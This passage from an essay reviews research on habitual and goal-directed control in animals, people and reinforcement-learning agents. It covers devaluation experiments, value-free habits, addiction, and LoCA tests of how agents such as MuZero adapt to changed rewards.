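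Their own model treats deliberation as something the animal pays for in time. The habit system is fast but approximate. The planner is slow, and the model assumes that it always finds the true value. Before each choice, the animal estimates the value of perfect information (VPI), which is how much it could expect to gain by knowing an action's true value. It deliberates about an action only if

VPI > R̄τ

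where R̄ is the average reward the animal has recently earned per unit of time and τ is how long deliberation takes. The right-hand side is the reward it would forgo while thinking.

Information has value only if it could change the choice. In the lever-and-chain example, suppose the lever's cached value is 9 on average, but there is a one-in-ten chance that the lever is really worth 4.4. In that case, the rat would gain 1 by switching to the chain, so perfect information about the lever is worth 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. If deliberation takes a second, the rat forgoes the reward it could have earned in that time. It should therefore deliberate if it has been earning 0.05 units a second, but press the lever immediately if it has been earning 0.5.

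Keramati and colleagues simulated devaluation after 40 training trials and after 240. After 40, the cached estimates for the available actions still overlapped, so the agent was still deliberating and adjusted its behaviour at once. After 240, the estimates had separated, and the agent barely changed its behaviour at first. But its average reward fell towards zero during the extinction test, so it lost little by taking time to think, and it eventually went back to deliberating. A heavily trained rat should therefore start taking longer to decide partway through the test, while a briefly trained rat should take about as long as it did before devaluation.

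Some evidence on decision times supports the general idea. Rats at a maze junction often pause and look back and forth between the arms, and they do this less as training goes on. In an experiment by Pessiglione and colleagues, people had to work out which of two symbols called for a response, and the rule later reversed without warning. They took longer to start responding while searching for the rule than once they were applying it, although the movement itself took the same time throughout. Keramati and colleagues see this as a sign of deliberation rather than hesitation, but hesitation could also delay a movement without slowing it. Their model also predicts that reaction times grow linearly with the number of options, whereas unpractised people's reaction times are well known to grow logarithmically.

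The accounts make different predictions for a well-trained animal with two actions available at once. Keramati and colleagues compare them with Dickinson's older theory, in which an action stays goal-directed as long as the animal experiences a correlation between how much it responds and how much reward it gets.

| After extensive training | Dickinson | Daw and colleagues | Keramati and colleagues |
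|---|---|---|---|
| One action, one outcome | Habit | Habit | Habit |
| Two actions, same outcome | Habit | Either | Goal-directed |
| Two actions, different outcomes of equal worth | Goal-directed | Goal-directed | Goal-directed |
| Two actions, different outcomes, one clearly better | Habit | Goal-directed | Habit |

The lever and chain belong in the last row. In Daw and colleagues' theory, control depends on how certain each controller is, and the gap between the two values is irrelevant. In Keramati and colleagues' theory, a rat that is sure the lever is better than the chain has no reason to refine its estimate of either value. In 2011, Keramati and colleagues knew of no test of this case. Bar Or and Klavir later trained mice on two levers with different rewards, and the mice still formed habits, which Daw and colleagues' theory does not easily explain. This result would support Keramati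 and colleagues only if both levers were available together and the mice clearly preferred one of the rewards.

### Habits that store no value

In both arbitration models, a habit comes from a cached value. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019) dispute this in *Habits without Values*. In their model, performing an action in a situation strengthens the link between the two, regardless of the outcome. Thorndike had proposed a similar idea long before in his law of exercise, by which repetition alone strengthens a response (*Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*).

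A value-free habit needs only a record of what the animal did:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α_H [A − H(s, a)]

H(s, a) is the strength of the habit of doing a in situation s, and α_H is its learning rate. A is 1 if the animal has just performed the action and 0 if it did something else. The equation has no reward term. Habit strength rises quickly at first and then levels off. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* reports the same pattern in people's own ratings of how habitual a new behaviour feels.

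Such a habit system could never find food by itself. It depends on the goal-directed system, which chooses the lever because pressing it brings food. The habit system learns to repeat those choices and can eventually make them without help. *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, by Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, describes a simulation in which one action earned a reward half the time and another earned nothing, until the two swapped after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed system soon favoured the newly rewarded action. The habit system kept favouring the old one until long afterwards, once the agent had been choosing the new action consistently.

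Miller and colleagues also cite neural evidence for separating habits from cached values. Lesions divide habitual from goal-directed behaviour fairly cleanly, but activity related to model-free and model-based learning appears in largely the same brain regions, which mostly overlap with the circuits for goal-directed behaviour. They therefore suggest that both kinds of learning belong to one goal-directed system that works with values. But a cached learner keeps pressing for a worthless pellet, so it is not goal-directed by the definition used in devaluation experiments, and the disagreement is partly about that definition.

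The distinction still matters in practice because the two kinds of habit respond differently to failure. After five worthless presses, the cached learner switched to the chain. If pressing the lever were instead a value-free habit with a strength of 0.90 and a learning rate of 0.1, the same five presses would raise its strength to 0.94. The habit would weaken only after something else made the rat act differently.

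Either account can explain why a well-trained rat ignores devaluation, so the standard test can't distinguish them. *Habits without Values* reports that the value-free model also reproduces the effect of reinforcement schedules on how fast habits form, which the 2005 model leaves out. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) varied how often people made a response separately from how much it was worth. More frequent responses became stronger habits, but these habits were only weakly related to habits as defined by value-based measures, so people may well have both kinds.

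### A dopamine signal for repetition

Much of the support for cached values in neuroscience comes from research on dopamine. Many dopamine neurons fire when a reward is better than expected and, after learning, fire at the cue that predicts it, much like the prediction error δ. A value-free habit would need a different teaching signal, one that measures how unexpected an action was. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) report such a signal in mice in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*. This signal corresponds to A − H in the equation for habit strength.

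Their mice heard a short burst of tones and had to go to one side if the tones were mostly low and to the other if they were mostly high. The researchers measured dopamine in the tail of the striatum, at the back of the region whose dorsal parts were studied in the lesion experiments. Dopamine there rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site. The response shrank as the mice learned the task and grew again when white noise replaced a familiar tone, which meant that the mice were making a familiar movement after an unfamiliar sound. It did not change significantly when a reward was larger or smaller than expected.

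To test whether mice learn from this signal, Greenstreet and colleagues used light to trigger dopamine release there as the mice made their choice. Over a session, the mice came to favour the side they had been choosing when the light came on. Triggering the release when the reward arrived had no such effect. The researchers also silenced neurons in the tail of the striatum at different stages of training. Silencing them made little difference to beginners, but the effect grew steadily once the mice chose correctly more than about 65% of the time. In the researchers' computer model, a value-free controller could not learn the task alone because it only repeated its own random choices, but combining it with a value-based controller made learning faster.

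This is good evidence that repetition has its own teaching signal, and it fits the idea that a system driven by value learns a task first and a value-free system then takes over. However, the main experiments did not include a devaluation test, so the claim that these associations would survive one rests on the models. The same region also responds to threats, and Greenstreet and colleagues leave open how it handles both repetition and threats. Dopamine signals also may not divide neatly into reward and repetition. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine in two other parts of the rat striatum tracked errors in predicting neutral cues as well as rewards. Knowing that one neutral cue follows another is part of a world model, so dopamine may help to train planners too.

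### The two-step task

Devaluation gives researchers only a few minutes of useful data per animal. Daw and others introduced the two-step task in 2011 to observe both kinds of control over hundreds of choices. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) describes a version with a story about space travel. The player picks one of two spaceships. Each ship flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. On the planet, the player picks one of two aliens, which may give the player treasure. Each alien's chance of doing so drifts slowly between 25% and 75%, so the player has to keep learning.

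Trials on which a ship goes to the planet it rarely visits distinguish the two kinds of learner. Suppose ship A usually flies to the red planet but this time lands on the blue one, where the player finds treasure. A cached learner that credits the ship with the reward will choose ship A again. A planner will switch to ship B, because that ship usually goes to the blue planet. Whether the flight was common or rare therefore changes how a reward affects the planner's next choice, but not the cached learner's.

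People typically show a mixture of both patterns. Researchers estimate the balance by fitting a model that calculates the value of each ship in both ways and takes a weighted average. When participants also had to keep numbers in mind during a trial, the planning pattern almost disappeared and the cached one remained. Kool and colleagues conclude that planning draws on limited mental resources, and that people weigh its benefits against its drawbacks. Planning takes time, the only drawback in Keramati and colleagues' model, but it also takes attention that could have gone to something else.

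On the original task, however, planning has almost no benefit. Akam and colleagues tuned a simulated planner and a simulated cached learner to earn as much reward as possible. The planner found a reward on 55.7% of trials and the cached learner on 55.8%. Neither did significantly better than an agent that chose its spaceship at random and learned only about the aliens. Simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also showed no advantage for planning. A person who doesn't plan on this task may therefore be able to plan but have noticed that it isn't worth the effort.

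Akam and colleagues then simplified the task so that planning would earn more reward, because animals won't plan unless it does. Common transitions now occurred 80% of the time, and each second-step state offered a single action. One state gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped every 50 trials. The planner's success rate rose to 64.9%, compared with 59.4% for the cached learner. But the change also made the cached learner appear to take account of whether transitions were common or rare, although it had no information about them. This happened because it had often already learned which first choice was better, which affected both the outcome of the trial and its next choice. Researchers can correct for this by including the tendency to repeat correct choices in their analysis.

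### Habits that imitate planning

Such corrections don't deal with a habit that responds to the right cues. If action A usually leads to state *a* and action B to state *b*, an agent could follow four fixed rules: after a reward in *a*, choose A; after a reward in *b*, choose B; after no reward in *a*, choose B; after no reward in *b*, choose A. Akam and colleagues found that a cached learner acquires these rules if it treats the previous trial's result as part of its present situation. It looks like a planner on the usual analysis, which compares each trial with the next, but it never predicts where an action will lead. The two can be distinguished because only the latest trial affects this learner's choice, whereas a planner's choices also reflect earlier trials.

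A more elaborate habitual agent removes even that clue. It assumes that the world is always in one of two hidden conditions, one where rewards are more likely in *a* and one where they are more likely in *b*. It uses its recent results to estimate which condition holds, then makes the response it has stored for that condition. In the simulations, its behaviour closely resembled the planner's, and it earned about as much reward. Model fitting could still distinguish the two, but each simulated session had 10,000 trials, while a typical person completes about 200.

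Akam and colleagues doubt that this explains most of the human results, because participants usually know how the task works before they begin and have only a few hundred trials in which to discover such a shortcut. They are more concerned about people with long practice, whose apparent planning no longer suffers when they do a second task at the same time, and about animals, which train for weeks. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* describes rats as planning on a task of this kind. Such a habit could exploit that task's 80% common transitions, which never changed for a given rat, and its occasional reward reversals.

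The successor representation is another way to get some of the results of planning without a search. An agent that uses it stores how often each action tends to lead to each later situation, and keeps the worth of those situations separately:

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) R(s′)

M(s, a, s′) is the number of future visits to s′ that the agent expects after taking action a in situation s, with later visits counting for less. R(s′) is again what s′ is worth now. For the lever, the agent has stored an expectation of 0.9 pellets. If pellets become worthless, it multiplies 0.9 by 0 and turns to the chain immediately, just as the planner did, so it would pass a devaluation test.

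A successor representation fails when the route changes instead of the reward. Suppose a rat has learned that a door leads to a hallway and the hallway leads to food. The experimenter then places the rat directly in the hallway, where it finds that the hallway now leads to an empty room. A planner combines the two steps and avoids the door. An agent with a successor representation has stored "door, then food" as a single long-run expectation, so it will go through the door again and must find no food there before it learns.

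An animal can therefore pass a devaluation test without searching through possible futures. Akam and colleagues think of model-based and model-free control as the ends of a spectrum. They still think it is worth asking whether an agent predicts the next state when it chooses. To test this, they suggest changing the task so that the first action's usual destination also reverses occasionally. A planner only has to update its model of where each action leads. The four fixed rules stop working, and a habit based on hidden conditions would have to track combinations of actions, destinations and rewards.

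## How does each control mode go wrong in animals and people?

Habitual control goes wrong when a person or animal keeps making a response after the reason for it has gone. Goal-directed control goes wrong when they plan competently for an outcome that is no longer worth having, or for a goal they should not have picked. They can also select a goal by habit and then plan how to reach it, which most resembles a misgeneralised goal in AI.

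### Habits that outlast their purpose

*Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood, Mazar and Neal, 2021) describes a professor who walks up to the entrance he has used for years, perhaps while thinking about his research, although he knows it has recently closed for renovations. *Habits of thought* (Morris, 2022) similarly describes people who take their usual route to work while knowing it is closed. Psychologists call such mistakes action slips. The professor knows the entrance is closed and wants to reach his office, but the familiar path triggers the old response before his knowledge or his goal affects what he does.

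Other slips work against a longer-term aim. *Cognitive Control of Eating* gives the example of someone who reaches for cookies while trying to avoid high-calorie snacks. The habit reflects the pleasant taste that has usually followed immediately, not delayed results such as weight gain. Unlike the food in a devaluation test, the cookies are still enjoyable, so the habit conflicts only with the person's long-term aim.

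A single slip does little to prevent the next one. *A New Look at Habits and the Habit-Goal Interface* (Wood and Neal, 2007) describes habits as building up slowly and changing little when a goal changes or a person occasionally responds differently. The repetition model of Miller and colleagues roughly illustrates why. Suppose the professor's habit of using the old door has a strength of 0.95 and a learning rate of 0.01. Ten days of using another door would lower the habit's strength only to about 0.86.

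Wood and colleagues took the example of the professor from a paper by Kruglanski and Szumowska (2020), who argue that goals drive habitual behaviour. On that view, he heads for the old door because he wants to reach his office and still treats the door as a way in. Wood and colleagues reply that the surroundings trigger the response directly, and they cite tests in which habits did not depend on hidden goals. If they are right, changing what someone wants will often leave the habit in place.

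However, a habit needs its trigger, so the professor would stop walking to the closed door if he moved to another university. A habit also can't find a way round an obstacle. When the professor reached the barrier, he had to start thinking, and he then went to a door that was still open. If he had been determined to get into the closed part of the building, he would have treated the barrier as another problem to solve, and might have looked for a window.

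Despite these limits, a single habitual response can do serious harm. A British tourist in Paris who looks right before stepping into the road may be hit by a car coming from the left. Wood and Neal point out that goals can lead people towards the cues that trigger their habits. For example, someone who goes to a bar every Friday to see friends may smoke there without planning to.

### Planning with an out-of-date value

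The planner in the lever-and-chain example cut the value of a pellet from 10 to 0 as soon as it became worthless. Real rats often can't do this until they have eaten the food in their new bodily state, a process Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine described as incentive learning.

A rat that has eaten pellets only when hungry may keep working for them when full, because it still values them as much as it did when hungry. Similarly, a person who has drunk cocoa only on cold evenings might order it on a hot afternoon and regret it after a few sips.

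*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) summarises a 1995 experiment in which hungry rats learned a sequence of two actions that earned food pellets, then filled up on their ordinary food. As in the similar experiment that Drummond and Niv describe, the rats immediately cut back only on the action nearer to the food. They cut back on the earlier action too if they had also eaten the pellets while full.

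If the rats' earlier action had been a simple habit, eating some pellets beforehand should not have changed it. Their response to the pellets' new value suggests that they had been acting to get the pellets all along, but had still valued them as they did when hungry.

The 2005 experiments used illness instead of a full stomach. Sixteen thirsty rats spent 15 sessions earning water by performing two actions in sequence. Half pressed a lever and then pulled a chain, and the other half did the reverse. In a single 30-minute session after that, the same sequence earned sugar solution. Eight rats received an injection of lithium chloride straight afterwards to make them ill. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sugar.

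The next day, the researchers tested both groups without any sugar or water. The rats that had fallen ill straight after the sugar performed the later action less than the other rats did, but performed the earlier one just as often. When the rats could later earn sugar again, both groups began at similar rates, but the group that had connected sugar with illness quickly cut back on both actions once they received it.

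In a second experiment, every rat fell ill straight after the sugar session. Before the test, half of them tasted the sugar again and the other half tasted water. Tasting the sugar again reduced the earlier action but made no difference to the later one. The illness had therefore made the sugar unpleasant, but the rats had to taste it again before this affected the earlier action.

Balleine and colleagues suggest that different processes control the two actions. In their account, actions close to the food respond directly to its signals, through the kind of learning that made Pavlov's dogs salivate at a sound, whereas earlier actions depend on how valuable the animal has found the food to be. This would also explain an apparent exception that Rescorla reported in the 1990s, in which rats cut back on pressing a lever or pulling a chain after one bout of illness, without tasting the food again.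 His rats did not have to push open a panel to reach the food, so the lever and chain were the last step before it. In an earlier experiment by Balleine and colleagues, removing the panel made lever pressing respond directly to a change in hunger.

It is less certain that the persistent rats were planning. Daw and colleagues offer an alternative explanation of incentive learning, in which the rats would have been acting from habit until they tasted the sugar again. This is plausible for the 2005 experiment because the rats had spent 15 sessions performing the same actions for water, on the kind of interval schedule that tends to produce habits. The groups were also small, with eight rats in each.

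If the usual explanation is right, experiencing the outcome can correct the mistake fairly quickly, as it did once the rats were earning sugar again. But the outcome may be a long way off. Someone could spend ten years training for a profession that appealed to them at 16, overcoming every obstacle on the way, before finding out they dislike the work.

### Goals chosen by habit

Planning also requires a goal, and choosing one by planning can be impractical. Kool and colleagues point out that a laboratory task may offer only a handful of goals, whereas ordinary life offers an enormous number. A person can't predict the result of everything they might do today. Kool and colleagues suggest that people store the value of pursuing a particular goal in a particular situation, just as a cached learner stores the value of an action.

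Their example is a journalist who reports on different events each day. Her goals are much the same every morning: find out what has happened, talk to her editor, get interviews, and write a draft. Getting interviews was worthwhile yesterday, so she can take up that goal again today out of habit. But she needs a new plan for getting them, because reaching a president takes different steps from reaching a dissident.

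Cushman (2013), in *The Paradox of Automatic Planning*, described a less useful version. Whenever he sat down to write a manuscript, he found himself wanting ice cream and soon went out to get some. The desire seemed automatic, but getting the ice cream was not, since he had to put on his shoes and go to the shop. He proposed that the brain region that learns which movements lead to reward (the basal ganglia, which include the striatum) can also learn which goals lead to reward. He presented this as a promising idea that still needed a lot of research.

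Cushman and Morris (2015), in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, tested the idea with a modified two-step task. On each trial, participants chose between two actions from a set of four. Suppose actions 1 and 3 usually led to a blue state and actions 2 and 4 to a red one. Each of the four also had the same low probability of leading to a green state instead.

In several experiments, a reward seemed to strengthen the goal a participant had been pursuing, even when the participant had not reached it. Suppose a participant chooses action 1 to reach the blue state, but lands in the green one and earns a reward there. A planner should not change its next choice, because all four actions are equally likely to lead to green. A simple habit would make the participant more likely to repeat action 1. But when the next trial offered action 3 and not action 1, participants became more likely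 to choose action 3, which had not earned the reward but also usually leads to blue.

This is a small laboratory example of how people can come to favour the wrong goal. Participants credited the blue state with a reward that came from the green one, then used their knowledge of the task to choose another action that would reach blue. The wrong goal resembles a misgeneralised one because people can pursue it competently, through actions that earlier rewards did not reinforce. However, the experiment shows only that past rewards bias which goal people choose, not that people would keep pursuing a goal after it had become worthless.

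*Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior* (Ballard, Waskom and colleagues, 2024) tested more directly for that kind of persistence. The 86 participants watched moving, coloured shapes and judged their main colour, shape or direction of motion. An on-screen symbol showed which of these three rules to use. Correct answers earned a reward 85% of the time under one rule and 15% under the other two. After a six-minute break, participants did another 192 trials, knowing they could no longer earn anything.

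The researchers expected that if a goal had become habitual, people would carry out the well-rewarded rule better than the others, still do so after the rewards stopped, and find it harder to switch to another rule. The first two predictions held. During the trials without rewards, participants were still more accurate with the previously well-rewarded rule and about 1.7% faster. But the researchers found no reliable evidence that people were worse at using another rule when it competed with the previously well-rewarded one.

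Rewards therefore made a goal easier to pursue without making it noticeably harder to give up. Since the symbol told participants which rule to use on every trial, the experiment is weaker evidence about how people pursue goals they choose themselves. Participants also practiced for a few sessions, whereas someone may pursue a career or a drug for years.

### Avoiding a punishment that is no longer there

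People sometimes keep pursuing a goal after being told to drop it. In *Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning*, Sharp, Russek and colleagues (2022) gave 192 people an online task with two possible actions. Either action could produce a gold circle, a black circle, both or neither, and participants had to learn the changing probabilities from experience. On some trials, the goal was to get the gold circle, which earned them a point, and the black circle had no effect. On others, the goal was to avoid the black circle, which lost them a point, and the gold circle earned nothing.

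The screen showed each circle's current value the whole time participants were choosing, so they didn't have to remember the goal. After each choice, they also saw what the other action would have produced. The goal changed on about 42% of the 160 trials.

A planner in this task would learn how often each action produces each circle and consider only the circle that currently matters. A cached learner would ignore the circles and repeat whichever action had recently earned points. Sharp and colleagues also looked for a third strategy, which they call goal perseveration. Someone using it learns the same probabilities as the planner but tries to get gold and avoid black on every trial, regardless of the instructions.

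Suppose the actions have these probabilities, and that someone who perseverates gives both circles equal weight:

| | Left action | Right action |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a gold circle | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Chance of a black circle | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Planner's value when the goal is to get gold | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Planner's value when the goal is to avoid black | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Perseverator's value under either goal | 0.1 | 0.3 |

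When the goal is to avoid black, the planner and the perseverator both choose right. When the goal is to get gold, the planner chooses left, but the perseverator still chooses right and gives up an average of 0.2 points to avoid a harmless black circle. The perseverator has as good a world model as the planner, and errs only by using a goal that no longer applies.

Participants used a mixture of all three strategies. On trials where the goal had just changed, the estimated effect of perseveration, in log-odds, was 0.33 for avoiding punishment and 0.11 for seeking reward. Only the effect for avoiding punishment was clearly different from zero. The effect of flexible planning was instead larger for seeking reward (0.52) than for avoiding punishment (0.12). People also planned more for reward when reward trials were more common, but did not significantly adjust their avoidance in the same way.

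Forgetting does not seem to explain these results, since a model in which participants planned normally but sometimes forgot the current goal fitted the choices less well. The evidence for a difference between reward and punishment is weaker than the overall evidence for perseveration, because the difference appeared only as a trend in data that Sharp and colleagues simulated from their best model.

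Sharp and colleagues regard perseveration as a way for a planner to save effort, not as a separate system. Someone who never switches goals doesn't have to keep bringing different information to mind. In simulations, one agent always tried to avoid punishment but planned flexibly for reward. It avoided punishment as well as a full planner did but earned less reward. That trade-off could suit someone who cares much more about avoiding losses than making gains. An agent that perseverated on both goals did worse overall, and the full planner earned roughly 40% more.

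The researchers also asked whether people who worry a lot find it harder to stop avoiding punishment. They found no significant relationship until they adjusted for other symptoms and for how participants approached the task (p = 0.04), and the result was no longer significant after a stricter correction for the number of tests (p = 0.08). Sharp and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. The relationship would fit the experience of someone who keeps planning for a danger after learning that it has passed, but it needs to be tested in a larger study.

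### Is addiction a habit?

Addiction helps test which control mode sustains harmful behaviour, because people with an addiction often keep using a drug while wanting to stop. Habit can't fully explain this, even though the drug use seems to no longer depend on its outcome. Someone who has run out of money, or whose dealer has moved, has to find another way to get the drug, and a fixed response to a familiar situation can't do that.

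In the best-known habit account of compulsive drug use, the neuroscientists Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins argue that people first take a drug because they want its effects, then increasingly out of habit, and that in some people this use becomes compulsive. They propose that control shifts along the way from the lower (ventral) part of the striatum to the dorsal part, which includes the dorsolateral area that lesion studies link to habits. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* notes that researchers have proposed a similar reliance on habit in obsessive-compulsive disorder and Tourette syndrome.

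Some animal evidence supports this account, although the result depends on how the animals were trained. In *Ethanol Seeking by Long Evans Rats Is Not Always a Goal-Directed Behavior*, Mangieri, Cofresí and Gonzales (2012) tried to explain two conflicting results with alcohol. In one earlier experiment, rats worked less for alcohol after researchers paired it with illness. In another, they seemed relatively insensitive to such a change. Only the second experiment used an interval schedule.

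Mangieri and colleagues therefore trained rats on different schedules. Some rats earned a sugar solution containing 10% alcohol, and others earned the same solution without alcohol. The researchers then paired the drink with illness in some rats and recorded how often each rat pressed the lever during an eight-minute extinction test. Their final analysis covered 137 rats.

| Drink and schedule | Less pressing after limited training? | Less pressing after extended training? |
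|---|---|---|
| Alcohol and sugar, ratio schedule | Yes | No |
| Alcohol and sugar, interval schedule | No | No |
| Sugar only, interval schedule | Yes | No |

On the interval schedule, rats became insensitive to devaluation sooner when the drink contained alcohol, as the habit account would predict. But alcohol did not always produce a habit immediately, since the briefly trained rats on the ratio schedule still adjusted to devaluation. Rats that earned only sugar also stopped adjusting after extended training, so alcohol was not necessary for a habit to form.

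These rats could form a habit partly because the same lever worked every day. Singer and colleagues (2018) removed that possibility in *Are Cocaine-Seeking "Habits" Necessary for the Development of Addiction-Like Behavior in Rats?* Their rats had to solve a new puzzle each day to get access to cocaine, so they could not get it by repeating a fixed sequence of movements.

The rats nevertheless developed several signs of addiction. They took more cocaine over time, became more motivated to get it, and kept taking it despite unpleasant consequences. After a period without the drug, cues associated with it strongly revived their efforts to get it. Some rats showed these signs much more than others, as some people do. Blocking dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens, which is part of the ventral striatum, reduced their drug seeking, but blocking it in the dorsolateral striatum did not. Singer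 and colleagues concluded that rats can develop addiction-like behaviour without first forming a habit of seeking the drug.

This is strong evidence against the idea that all addiction depends on habitual drug seeking, but weaker evidence about drug taking. Once they solved the puzzle, the rats could take the cocaine in the same way each time, so taking it might still have become a habit. People may likewise plan carefully to buy cigarettes and then light one without thinking.

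Lee Hogarth makes a broader case that drug use in addiction is goal-directed in *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect* (2020). He argues that people with an addiction place a very high value on the drug, especially when distressed. In laboratory choices, more severely dependent people tend to choose the drug more often or be willing to pay more for it, and stress or low mood can increase this preference. Most of the human studies he reviews found no greater tendency towards habits in drug users. He suggests that the exceptions may have arisen because participants were not engaged in the task and so had not learned what their actions did, a familiar weakness of devaluation tests.

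Hogarth also notes that drug-exposed animals often stop behaving habitually when they face more complex decisions or when their responses still earn rewards. Both conditions are common in human drug use, so it is risky to draw conclusions about addiction from a rat pressing a single lever in an extinction test.

Incentive learning could help explain why the drug becomes so valuable. If someone drinks while miserable and feels better, they may learn that alcohol is worth more in that state and plan to get it the next time they feel miserable. The process by which a rat learns that pellets are unappealing on a full stomach could therefore also make a harmful goal more attractive.

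A person can place a high value on something they wouldn't endorse on reflection. *The Addict in Us all* distinguishes habits from cue-triggered cravings, which it calls incentive salience desires, and says that either can influence behaviour without the other. It treats these cravings as one cause of addiction and the habits as an effect of it. On this view, someone could plan how to satisfy a strong craving for a drug and also have a habit of taking it in certain places.

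Habitual goal selection offers a compromise between the two accounts. Ballard and colleagues suggest that a person with an addiction may have "goal habits", such as looking for new ways to get the drug, as well as simpler habits of approaching it when they see a cue. Their experiment did not find the loss of flexibility this idea predicts, but it tested rules in a short task, not drugs. Singer's results are compatible with the idea, because a daily puzzle rules out a habitual sequence of movements but not a habit of making cocaine the goal.

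Whichever explanation is right, habitual responses alone can't keep an animal or person pursuing something harmful when the obstacles keep changing. That requires planning, even if habit selects the goal or takes over once the drug is at hand. To test whether the goal itself is a habit, researchers could make cocaine worthless to a trained rat and then give it an unfamiliar puzzle to solve for the drug. A rat that sought cocaine because it valued the drug should lose interest, whereas a rat whose goal is habitual should still try to solve the puzzle.

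## Do reinforcement-learning agents behave like planners or like creatures of habit?

Reinforcement-learning agents can behave like planners or like creatures of habit, and knowing that an agent has a world model isn't enough to predict which. Some agents built to plan keep heading for a reward after it has lost most of its value, and some trained with model-free methods learn to plan.

The alignment researcher Adam Shimi explored the connection in *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*. A textbook's comparison of habits with model-free learning reminded him of an example by Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher. Shah imagined two programs that play noughts and crosses. One works out the best move from the rules each time, and the other looks up its move in a giant table. The first seems more goal-directed, even though both play in exactly the same way.

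Shimi thought the two distinctions were linked but not necessarily the same. Shah had also described a robot that only twitches as an example of something without a goal. The robot isn't planning, but its twitching is hardly a habit either, because a habit suits the situation in which the animal learned it.

Shah replied that model-based agents are typically goal-directed, because they search for actions that lead to high reward, but powerful model-free agents usually are too. His examples included OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which play the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. He saw a smooth spectrum between habitual and goal-directed thinking, and even a program that solves mazes by always following the right-hand wall seemed somewhat goal-directed to him. But he agreed that a model-based agent would be less goal-directed if it failed to update its model when the environment changed.

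Shah's examples show that model-free training can produce behaviour that looks purposeful, but not what these agents would do if winning no longer had any value, which a devaluation test would measure.

### A devaluation test for artificial agents

In *The LoCA Regret* (2020), van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues adapted the idea behind such tests to artificial agents. Their test, Local Change Adaptation (LoCA), uses an environment with two end points, T1 and T2. In the first phase of training, the agent earns a reward of 4 for reaching T1 and 2 for reaching T2, so it learns to head for T1 from almost everywhere.

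The researchers then cut the reward at T1 to 1 and start the agent only in a small zone around T1. The zone has a one-way boundary, so the agent can't leave before the episode ends. It can learn that T1 is now worth 1, but it doesn't see the rest of the environment. Finally, they start the agent somewhere else and see which way it goes.

T2 is now the better destination from almost everywhere. In a simple grid, van Seijen and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.97, so a reward loses 3% of its value for each step of delay. At first, T1 was the better choice even if it was up to 22 steps farther away than T2. After the change, T2 had the same advantage over T1. An agent that can combine the new reward with what it already knows about the environment should switch to T2 immediately.

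This is much like letting a rat learn, away from the lever, that it no longer wants the food. The researchers also switch off the agent's learning during tests, which serves the same purpose as withholding food in an extinction test. But the comparison isn't exact, because T1 still has some value and the agent keeps practising the last few moves towards it, as if the rat had gone on taking pellets from the tray.

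In the original version, training then resumed across the whole environment, with regular pauses for testing. The score, called LoCA regret, is the number of training steps until the agent reliably reaches T2, weighted by how often it still fails. An agent that failed every test for 1,000 steps and then passed every test would score 1,000. In the grid, a planner that recalculated all its values from its world model scored 0, while Sarsa(λ), a model-free learner that relies on cached values, scored about 14,900.

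MuZero, known for mastering board games and Atari games, behaved somewhere between a planner and a creature of habit. It learns a world model and searches a tree of possible moves before it acts. Van Seijen and colleagues tested it on a version of Mountain Car, in which an underpowered cart must climb a hill. With the best settings they tried, MuZero scored about 2,200 and Sarsa(λ) about 7,300.

MuZero's advantage does not seem to come from learning faster in general, because MuZero with the same settings needed slightly more training than Sarsa(λ) when both learned the second task from scratch. MuZero had therefore learned something in the first phase that helped it adapt, but it still fell well short of the ideal score of 0. PlaNet, another agent with a world model, never learned the task well enough for the researchers to score it. They suspected that the 80 to 120 moves needed to reach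 an end point were too many for it to plan.

### Why a world model is not enough

In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified the test. They called an agent adaptive if it could get close to the best possible reward from anywhere in the environment while still training only near T1. To find out what adaptation requires, they began with three simple planners that each kept a separate entry for every position in a grid.

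| Planner | What its world model predicts | Which value it updates at each step | Adapts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| mb-1-r | One step ahead | That of a randomly chosen position | Yes |
| mb-1-c | One step ahead | That of its current position | No |
| mb-2-r | Two steps ahead | That of a randomly chosen position | No |

All three learned the first task about equally fast, so their performance in training did not indicate how differently they would respond to the change.

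The planner mb-1-c failed because it looked only one step ahead and used stored values for everything beyond that. During the second phase, it updated only the values of positions near T1. Its world model contained enough information to work out that it should now go to T2, but it never did the calculation for positions outside the zone.

The planner mb-2-r had a different problem. Its model predicted where the agent would be two steps after an action, but that position also depends on the agent's second action. During the first phase, the second action was nearly always another step towards T1, and the model learned this pattern as if the environment caused it. Outside the zone, the planner kept predicting the results of its old behaviour.

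Van Seijen and colleagues had found a similar problem in their grid. Planners whose models predicted two or five steps ahead learned a new task from scratch slightly faster than a planner with a one-step model. But their LoCA scores were much worse, at about 24,900 and 34,800, compared with 1,700 for the one-step planner. Improving an agent's performance on its training task can therefore make it less able to adjust when the task changes.

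After the change, the two planners that failed did worse than Sarsa(λ), which kept to its habit of going to T1 and collected the reward of 1 there. The planners had only partly updated their plans. They mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing, probably because the new low values near T1 made them turn back and the old high values farther away made them head towards it again.

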